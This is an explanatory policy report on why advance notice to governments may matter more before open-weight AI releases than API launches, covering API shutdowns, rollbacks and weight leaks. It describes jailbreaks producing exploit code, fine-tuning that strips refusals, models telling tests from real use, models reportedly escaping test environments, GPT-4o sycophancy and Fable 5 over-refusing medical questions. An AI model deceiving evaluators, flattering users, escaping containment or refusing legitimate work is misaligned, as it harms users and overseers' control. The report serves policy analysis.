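# Why advance notice matters more for open-weight releases than for API deployments

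## What are open-weight and API releases, and what is advance notice?

Developers make large AI models available in two main ways. In an API deployment, the model stays on the developer's servers, or on a partner's, and users send requests to it over the internet. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the trained model as files that anyone can download. Anthropic's Claude models run behind an API. Llama 4, from Meta, and R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, are open-weight models.

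A model's release mode, meaning how its developer makes it available, affects what anyone can do if the model turns out to be dangerous. A developer can cut off an API customer or shut down the service, but it can't delete copies of published weights from other people's computers. Authorities in the US and the EU have begun to ask developers to tell them early about their most capable models. Some people conclude from the difference between the two release modes that such advance notice is most valuable when a developer plans to publish weights.

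### What the weights are

These models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives from the previous layer by a strength, called a weight, then adds up the products and passes a function of the sum to the next layer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of examples so that the model makes fewer mistakes. By the end, the weights hold what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

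Copying a trained model costs almost nothing compared with training it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 405 gigabytes at one byte per weight or 810 gigabytes at two, so the whole model fits on an ordinary backup hard drive.

People often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates what the developer has released. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. They can still run and alter it, which is why the paper treats the weights as the most important part for governance.

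### What an API customer gets

An application programming interface (API) is a set of rules that lets one piece of software send requests to another. A customer's program sends a prompt to the developer's servers, which run the model and send back an answer. The customer never holds the weights. The customer usually pays by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4 at $10 per million tokens sent and $30 per million received.

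Every API request passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can monitor use, limit how many requests a customer sends, check who the customer is and block the account. Solaiman and colleagues count this among the benefits of APIs. They also list drawbacks, including that the model may change without warning and that customers have to send sensitive data to someone else.

### What a download adds

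A person who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer knowing. The biggest models need expensive hardware. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. Renting chips from a cloud company avoids the upfront cost, and small models need far less hardware. For example, a reduced version of R1 with 8 billion weights runs on a personal computer. A hospital or a bank may want to run a model privately to keep its records in-house, but the same privacy is useful to someone who wants help with a crime.

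The downloader can also change the model. Fine-tuning is further training on new examples, and it takes far less data and computing power than the original training. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, gave a benign example in its 2024 report on models with widely available weights, where a model is fine-tuned on text from a language that the original training data lacked. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, such as a model's trained habit of refusing to help with weapons. Without any new data, a downloader can merge several models, cut out some of the weights, or store them at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.

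API customers can sometimes fine-tune models too, and Bengio and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. The fine-tuned model stays on the provider's servers, though, and the provider can still withdraw it.

Anyone who downloads the weights can also pass on copies, altered or unaltered. Developers typically publish weights on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, but the French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. A licence may forbid certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can do much to enforce it. They cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models in violation of the licence terms.

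An API customer can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. One method is distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art system. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it does not directly advance the state of the art, but it does spread abilities, including those of models whose developers keep the weights private.

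Some releases fall between a plain API and a free download. A developer can gate the download so that only vetted researchers receive the weights, which works only as long as every recipient keeps the files private. Meta tried this with its first LLaMA model in early 2023, and the weights leaked online that March. A cloud company can host a closed model for its developer, or an open-weight model for customers who would rather not run it themselves. A developer can also sell access to its own open-weight model, as DeepSeek did with V3, charging 27 cents or less per million tokens sent to its API while giving the weights away. Many people can therefore use an open-weight model without handling the weights, but it still counts as an open-weight release because anyone can download them.

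### Notice, access, testing, waiting and approval

Public debate about pre-release rules often confuses five arrangements. Suppose a developer writes to a government agency on 1 March that it will publish a model's weights on 31 March. The letter is notice. If the developer also lets the agency use the model from 5 March, the agency has access. If the agency's staff spend two weeks trying to get the model to break into practice networks, and record what happens, they are doing pre-release testing. A rule that forbids publication before 31 March, whatever anyone finds, creates a waiting period. A rule that forbids publication until the agency agrees creates an approval requirement. Advance notice in the strict sense requires only the letter, and may or may not come with access.

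Notice alone gives officials a release date and a description of the model. They can ask questions, warn the people who defend likely targets, or ask to see the model, but they have to rely on the developer's account of what it can do. The notice's usefulness depends largely on what it must contain. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model, its risks and the measures against them before placing the model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu edition) lists both direct downloads and APIs among the ways of placing a model on the market.

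The AI Act itself also requires notice, but with a different trigger. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, providers must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets a threshold of computing power or capability, or after they learn that it will. Because this deadline depends on the model's scale or abilities rather than its release, officials may learn that a powerful model exists without learning when the public will get it, or in what form.

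Officials with access to a model can check the developer's description of it. They can also use the model, for instance to search government software for flaws before attackers do. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, provides for voluntary access for up to 30 days before a developer releases a model to other trusted partners. The level of access can vary. An agency with an ordinary API account sees what a customer sees, while one that holds the weights can try altering the model as a downloader would.

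Testing produces findings that other people can act on. Tests of an open-weight model need to cover altered versions as well as the one the developer publishes, and Bengio and colleagues call for additional testing of such models for this reason. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned them for harmful use and reported that the results stayed below its thresholds for high capability. NTIA recommended in 2024 that the US government set criteria for which models should be tested before their weights become widely available. A developer or an outside auditor can also run tests without government involvement. Any tester may miss dangerous abilities because models can distinguish tests from real use, a problem that Bengio and colleagues say has become more common.

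Officials also need time to use what they learn, and notice without a waiting period could reach them the night before a release. A waiting period sets a minimum time between notice and release. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) proposes a voluntary version for the United States, in which CAISI, a testing centre within the Commerce Department, would examine a model two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found serious hacking abilities, the federal cybersecurity agency could help public bodies and companies check their defences. A waiting period by itself gives a government no power to block a release, so the developer may go ahead when the period ends.

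A government can stop a release outright only if the release needs its approval. For an open-weight model, that means preventing the developer from publishing the weights, as dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* explains, and for a closed model it could mean preventing the provider from offering access. One option NTIA set out in 2024 was for an agency to review and approve a model's licence before the developer released the weights. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that mandatory reviews have no force without a ban on the models that fail them.

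The White House order disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance, so on paper it offers access without requiring approval. In practice, an access arrangement can work like an approval requirement. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the resulting framework voluntary in name only, and MacCarthy agrees because any company that declines to cooperate faces the threat of export controls.

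### The argument in five steps

The case for more notice before open-weight releases is that nobody can take the weights back. The dri.es article, which argues that governments should only rarely block releases, calls this the strongest argument for restricting open weights. People on opposing sides of the wider dispute also accept it. Microsoft's July 2026 open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which had more than 270 signatories by early August, argues against prohibiting open-weight models but concedes that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Three days after the letter, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, made the same point.

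Neither Amodei nor Bengio and colleagues ask for special notice rules for open-weight models. Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and the letter proposes no notice rule of any kind. Bengio and colleagues describe a debate over whether some open-weight models should face extra requirements, such as more rigorous testing, or be exempt from others, such as reporting duties.

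Set out in full, the argument has five steps, and each has to survive a question of its own.

1. A developer can restrict an API model, or switch it off, after launch. The test is *How far can an API model be restricted after launch?*, since a cut-off may come late or miss some users.
2. Nobody can recall published weights. *What can still be done once weights are published?* asks how much that leaves to the developer, to the sites that host the files and to the authorities.
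3. So action before release is the only leverage that a government has over weights. Whether that leverage amounts to anything is the subject of *What could a government do with notice of an open-weight release?*
4. So notice is worth more before an open-weight release than before an API deployment. This takes two questions. *How much more is notice worth when a release cannot be undone?* deals with the size of the difference. *Do closed models already give the warning?* deals with the possibility that officials have already seen the same abilities in an earlier model behind an API.
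5. So notice rules should differ by release mode. The answer to *Should notice rules differ by release mode?* depends partly on how the rules in the United States, China and the EU treat weights now, and on whether a duty to give notice before publishing them would be lawful and workable.

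## How far can an API model be restricted after launch?

The argument for special notice rules starts from the claim that a developer can restrict an API model, or switch it off, after launch. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) urged developers to prepare in advance to quickly block some users, disable some functions or withdraw the whole model. Companies have since done most of these things to large commercial models, so there are now real examples of how long they take. Developers can't begin any of these measures until somebody notices a problem.

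### Filtering requests

The fastest measure is a filter on individual requests. Providers run smaller AI systems, called classifiers, alongside the main model to check what users ask and what the model writes. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes classifiers that check an answer while the model is still generating it. If one flags a serious risk, generation can pause while a larger model reviews the conversation, and a forbidden answer never reaches the user.

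Users can sometimes get past a model's safeguards with a specially worded prompt called a jailbreak. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request. To stop a new jailbreak, the provider may have to train a new classifier, which takes longer than blocking a request. Anthropic did this in June 2026 for Claude Fable 5, then its most powerful generally available model. The work took about two weeks, and the new classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

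Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's filters broad from the start. ForkLog's *Anthropic Unveils Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that they covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to distill the model, and were supposed to pass blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. But *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that the model refused 1,115 of 1,122 items on RareBench, a test of medical diagnosis, while Opus 4.8 and two other models refused none. The API returned empty answers, with no sign of the promised switch to Opus 4.8. A provider can make a filter as broad as it likes, but a broad filter blocks doctors as well as attackers.

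### Closing accounts and choosing customers

A provider can close an account immediately, but it first has to connect misuse to the account. Misuse can be hard to recognize from a single conversation, because a security engineer and an attacker may ask the same question. OpenAI therefore reviews flagged accounts across many conversations. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 so that its staff could look back for malicious activity. Some customers disliked the change. A banned user may also return under another name unless the provider checks identities well.

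When a provider can't yet tell who is misusing its model, it can limit usage for everyone. In one scenario in *Deployment Corrections*, a developer caps the number of prompts per hour for several months while it identifies the attackers and tightens its controls.

It is simpler to limit a model to named customers, which only takes a list, than to exclude a group from a model already on general sale, which requires the provider to sort its existing users. Location roughly indicates a user's country, but users can route their traffic through a server elsewhere, and location doesn't show nationality. Business customers make the sorting harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a foreign employee may reach a model through a company's internal tools, and that an automated program may call it without anyone logging in.

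### Rolling back a version

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. By Sunday the company had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with each conversation, and on Monday it began moving everyone back to the previous version. The full rollback took about 24 hours because the company had to keep the service stable, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

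OpenAI needed about three days from the start of the rollout to recognise the problem, and another day or two to reverse it. Its checks before launch had missed the sycophancy, which no test measured. The automated tests looked good and a small group of trial users liked the update, although some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly" off. This fault was easy to spot because anyone chatting with the model could see it, whereas a user who gets good help with a cyberattack has no reason to complain.

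A rollback also needs an acceptable earlier version. If every version of the model has the new ability that causes concern, the developer would have to withdraw the model.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

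Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Their report reached the government. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, says that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model and that the company refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

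At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. It barred the company from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable or Mythos without a licence, inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that it did so late the same evening, less than seven hours after receiving the directive. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

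Sacks said that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable, but Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. If the finding is right, though, the shutdown hurt ordinary users a great deal but barely hindered attackers, who could switch to another model with much the same capability.

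Restoring the models took much longer than shutting them down. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a select group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained its new classifier. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes the department's letter telling Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own services, with access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms to follow.

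### Was access to the models an export?

Legal commentators described the directive as the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Earlier controls covered chip shipments or transfers of model weights. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence and avoids the public consultation that precedes a new rule. But an export licence only makes sense if something leaves the country or reaches a foreigner, and it isn't obvious that either happened here.

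*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 Harvard Law Review blog essay, gives reasons to doubt that it is. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Commerce Department has traditionally understood release as handing over the technology itself, with source code as the standard example. In 2016 it explained that potential access does not count as release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights, architecture or code.

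According to the essay, Commerce will probably reply that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to release, but the rules for ordinary software are a precedent against that argument. They exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, which creates a similar risk of copying.

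Rozenshtein is a little less critical of the government and calls its legal framework plausible on its face. He suggests that some outputs could count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use tools for cyberattacks. On that theory, a ban on all foreign access would be justified only if Anthropic's filters could not block such outputs. The Harvard essay objects that Commerce's letter targeted the models and did not mention outputs. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case for acting first. Export controls have long covered intangible technology and software, so officials who fear a dangerous release can stop access and argue about the technical merits later.

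The existing text better supports those who doubt that export controls cover remote access. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that members thought current law did not cover it. This legal weakness did not slow the shutdown, because Anthropic complied at once. A customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court on 23 June to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

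This dispute concerns the government's power to compel a withdrawal. Anthropic could have withdrawn Fable 5 voluntarily, whatever export law provides, just as OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update. In July, House members proposed a clearer power for cases where a provider won't act. Their AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a frontier model after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

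### GPT-5.6, narrowed before launch

Officials asked for limits on GPT-5.6 before the public had the model. OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities. Two White House offices, for cyber policy and for science and technology, then asked for a staggered release, as The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* reports. OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 government-approved organisations on 26 June, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

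Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, note that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, in contrast with Anthropic's position. That description may be generous, since Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* cites sources who say that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn against a public launch without approval. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* relays an Axios report that Commerce cleared the wider release after further government testing. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* gives 9 July as the date of the public launch, 13 days after the preview began.

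OpenAI complained that the delay kept useful tools from businesses and from people who defend computer systems. But the delay was much easier to apply than the restriction on Fable 5. OpenAI had a short list of customers to admit and no existing users to sort by nationality, and nobody outside the preview had built a product on the model yet. Notice was clearly useful before this API launch, so anyone who wants special rules for weights has to show that it is more useful before an open-weight release.

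### What a switch-off leaves behind

Harm can occur before anyone reacts. Fable 5 was available for three days before the directive. Researchers at a partner company reported the jailbreak, but a criminal with the same technique would have kept quiet and continued using it. Detection can be slow even when the provider runs the model. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and moved around the internet unchecked for four days, in an incident that arose from testing rather than customer use.

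Withdrawing a model also does not delete the answers it has already given. If it has written working attack code for a customer, the customer still has the code. If the provider has kept records of the conversations, they may help investigators find out who received the code and warn the likely victims, though they help less if the attack has already happened.

Customers can use distillation to train another model on an API model's answers, and the original provider has no control over the resulting copy. According to the Harvard essay, Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract abilities from its models through systematic queries. In well under three days, a customer could collect the roughly 1,000 examples that Bengio and colleagues mention. The copy is usually partial, and its maker needs a decent model to start from.

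A provider can control an API model only while it keeps the weights secure. Anyone who steals them can do everything that a downloader of published weights can, even if the provider closes its API.

A shutdown also hurts the people who depend on the model. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. According to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, Legion said each day without the model eroded the company's ability to survive. Customers could switch to Opus 4.8, but Greenberg Traurig advised them to check first whether their contracts, data rules and internal validation procedures allowed it. This harm also gives a provider a reason to hesitate. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic declined to pull Fable 5 when officials asked and pulled it only when ordered to. The longer a model has been on sale, the more businesses will rely on it and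 the harder it will be to decide to withdraw it.

The first step of the argument therefore holds for future use of the provider's own copy, which the provider can stop serving as long as somebody detects the problem and the provider is willing to act or the government can make it. An API deployment can still be as irreversible as an open-weight release where harm has already been done, the weights have been stolen, or the model has been distilled into copies.

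## What can still be done once weights are published?

After a developer publishes weights, other people copy them for ordinary reasons. Some upload mirrors in case the original disappears, some compress the model to run on cheaper hardware, and some fine-tune it for a new task and publish the result. All of these copies keep working if the developer takes the original down.

### WizardLM-2 in 2024

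Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, on 15 April 2024 and deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. Android Authority reported that the team said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required check for abusive or offensive output. By then, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to both sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

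Microsoft built the largest version, WizardLM-2 8x22B, on Mistral's open-weight Mixtral 8x22B. The resulting model has 141 billion weights, which take up 282 gigabytes at two bytes each. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, launched it almost as Microsoft was withdrawing it, and kept inviting people to try it. Other people made compressed copies, which use as little as one bit per weight. One set, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B GGUF*, had 65,887 downloads in one month around the start of 2025. It was one of 18 compressed versions, and someone had fine-tuned another model from it.

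Copies of WizardLM-2 are still available more than two years after its withdrawal. In April 2026 a commercial host, DeepInfra, still offered the smaller version (*WizardLM-2-7B*, 2024). In July 2026 a full-size re-upload, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, had 9,808 downloads in the previous month. That count includes repeat and automated downloads, so the number of people is probably smaller. Microsoft had released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable and lets anyone redistribute it.

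Nobody had found WizardLM-2 to be dangerous, though, and the hosts had no pressing reason to look for copies. The case shows how fast weights spread, but not how many copies a determined effort could remove.

### The LLaMA leak in 2023

Meta tried to remove copies of its first LLaMA model after the leak of March 2023, which began with a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that the model was soon easy to get through several BitTorrent downloads. Someone asked Meta, on its own GitHub page, to add a BitTorrent link. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that 4chan users said they were running the model on their own machines. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, warned users not to upload the weights.

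On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a takedown notice that named one repository, "llama-dl", and claimed that most of other users' copies of it also infringed Meta's rights. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. A single notice can therefore remove many repositories from a cooperative website, at least when the developer has a copyright claim. Meta's notice did not affect the torrents, which GitHub did not host.

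### Kimi K3 and other models in 2026

The Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). By mid-August, MacCarthy had cited cybersecurity researchers who said the model had escaped from its test environment. Moonshot can publish a corrected version, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fix for an open-weight model works only if users choose to install it.

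Their view has some credibility because one of the two organisations behind the framework, Z.AI, publishes open-weight models itself. The other is Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They accept that if a published model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, the rest of the ecosystem has to respond. Z.AI let vetted security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model first and published the weights last.

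Altered versions add a further problem, because one skilled team can publish a version without guardrails for thousands of people who could never have made it themselves. MacCarthy describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, asked a Chinese open-weight model without its guardrails for help making poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. That doesn't prove the answer would have worked, but the model had clearly stopped refusing such requests.

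### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

A developer that can't control copies can try to build protection into the weights before it publishes them. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on a small number of examples can undo trained refusals, so these offer little protection. A hostile downloader can run the model without classifiers like those that protect Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, though such classifiers may still prevent accidents and deter people with little skill.

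Another approach, unlearning, tries to make a finished model forget a dangerous subject, but it has worked poorly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. According to Tse and colleagues, unlearning tends to hide knowledge rather than erase it, and researchers have broken leading methods with as few as ten training examples.

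Filtering dangerous material out of the training data before training starts works better because the model never sees it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as methods applied after training did.

Filtering pretraining data can be cheap to reverse even when it makes a model more resistant to fine-tuning. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, discuss an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues on a language model with 6.9 billion weights. Recovering the filtered ability took up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, far more than it takes to undo refusal training. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that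 this would still cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data and knew how to use it.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran a similar test on protein language models. These learn from protein sequences instead of text, and biologists use them to predict things like the effect of a mutation. The team trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, some on all the data and some without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins, especially the larger models, and hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning then restored almost all of the lost performance, and for the largest model it cost $47 to $79 in computing time.

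The most encouraging recent result comes from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which combined filtering with active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed medical documents from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They measured how well the suppression lasted by counting the tokens of medical text each model needed in fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model.

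| Method, in a model with about 1 billion weights | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering individual words and word fragments | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens |

Suppression multiplied the effort by about 20 compared with document filtering alone, but only tripled it in the smallest model, which had 113 million weights. General ability fell only slightly, although the model became somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. The suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one on medical exam questions after much longer fine-tuning.

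The protection is still weak in absolute terms. Glarou and Jaggi trained on about 20 tokens per weight, or roughly 20 billion tokens for the largest model, so undoing the suppression took about one ten-thousandth as much text as the original training. Encouragingly, they found that larger models took more work to restore, as did Maiwald and colleagues. But the largest model in these three experiments had 6.9 billion weights, compared with 405 billion for the biggest Llama 3.1, and nobody knows whether the trend continues that far.

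A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user gives it or that it finds with a search tool. Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. It works better for subjects that depend on specialised knowledge, such as virology, than for hacking, which overlaps so much with ordinary programming that a developer would probably struggle to remove hacking skills without making the model worse at programming.

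Developers have to apply all of these methods before publication, so they don't give anyone a way to act afterwards. Filtering has to happen before training begins. A government that first hears of a model a month before release is too late to ask for filtering, unless the developer is willing to retrain it.

### Hosting sites and cloud companies

After weights are published, governments can still put pressure on the businesses that store and run models, and through them reach most ordinary users. The claim in step 3 of the argument, that action before release is the only leverage a government has over weights, is therefore too strong. But governments have much less power over a skilled person who already has a copy and a machine to run it on.

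MacCarthy thinks a ban on a dangerous open-weight model could work. He argues that bad actors would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban can apply to those services. He also quotes Tony Peng, an AI reporter who disagrees. Peng says that published weights are "shared globally in minutes", and that a ban would stop legitimate American users while bad actors abroad downloaded the files.

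Peng has the stronger argument about downloading. Downloading all 282 gigabytes of WizardLM-2 8x22B would take about 38 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. The LLaMA leak shows that people don't need Hugging Face to share weights. A ban on hosting would still affect companies that obey the law, as well as casual users who haven't downloaded the model and won't search hard for it. It wouldn't stop anyone who already has a copy, anyone willing to use a torrent, or users of foreign platforms such as ModelScope in China.

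MacCarthy's case is stronger when it comes to running the model. Many people can store a very large model, but few own the hardware to run it at a reasonable speed. A cloud company that offers the model by name can remove it from its catalogue, which cuts off every customer who relied on that service. Customers who rent chips and load their own files are harder to stop, because the cloud company may not know which model they are running. Identity checks on customers would help. Tse and colleagues consider the main controls left after release to be such checks and monitoring of use by hosting platforms and businesses that deploy the model.

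MacCarthy concedes that companies and customers outside US jurisdiction are the real gap, and he wants the US to close it by cooperating with China. American companies already have some reach abroad. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that US chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. The US government could in principle make those cloud services refuse a particular model, but the companies would lose business, and customers could move to a provider outside US jurisdiction.

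*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". Computing power may be one such chokepoint, since chips can't be copied like files. Controls on the open models themselves look less promising. According to an article in Just Security, they would destroy open access and do little about domestic misuse. Chip controls are also poorly suited to restricting a single model, because a buyer can use the same chip for any model.

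### Licences and liability

Licences mainly restrain people who have something to lose by breaking them. A company with customers and lawyers will usually avoid a model whose licence forbids its intended use, but a criminal will ignore the licence. Tse and colleagues also cite research showing that altered models on hosting platforms don't reliably keep the use restrictions of the originals, so even a careful user may not know about them.

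Liability could apply to more people than a licence does, because a victim can sue someone who never agreed to one. But it isn't settled who is responsible when an altered open-weight model causes harm. The original developer, the person who altered it, the host and the final user may all have played a part. Under the EU's Code of Practice, someone who significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk becomes its provider, with a provider's duties.

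To hold anyone liable, investigators first have to trace the harm to a model and a person. Researchers are developing marks in the weights that investigators could use to identify a model even after somebody has modified it. These make anonymous misuse harder, but Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat them with some effort. Liability therefore works best against identifiable companies and does little against users who are anonymous or in countries that won't cooperate. Those companies include the original developer, who may become more careful before release if a lawsuit is likely afterwards.

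### Hardware and age

Even without government action, hardware limits who can use the largest models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes open weights as available to anyone "with access to the needed computing power". Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors because it takes both computing power and expertise. These requirements exclude many amateurs, but not states or well-funded criminal groups, which are also the users that hosting bans and licences are most likely to miss.

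Running a published model is easier than the size of its original files suggests. Storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen cuts the memory required to about a quarter, usually with some loss of quality. Users also don't each need their own hardware, because a criminal group could sell access to an altered model from one set of servers, much as a legitimate company sells access through an API.

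Most users also move on from a published model as better ones appear, and its marginal risk falls once substitutes offer the same help. For hacking, the absolute risk can fall too, because defenders fix the flaws the model could find. Dangerous biological knowledge doesn't go out of date in the same way. A replacement may also be more dangerous than the model it replaces, and if it has open weights, nobody can recall it either.

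## How much more is notice worth when a release cannot be undone?

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, but if it waits, it can still publish them later. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, often using the example of building on land that can't be restored. Their main result is that a chance to learn before acting is worth more when the action is irreversible.

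### Option value

The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and to Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A planner who doesn't know what the forests are worth might compare the value of the road with the average of the forests' possible values. Henry showed that this method leads to irreversible decisions too often, even for a planner who is indifferent to risk, because it ignores the chance to learn more while the forests are still standing.

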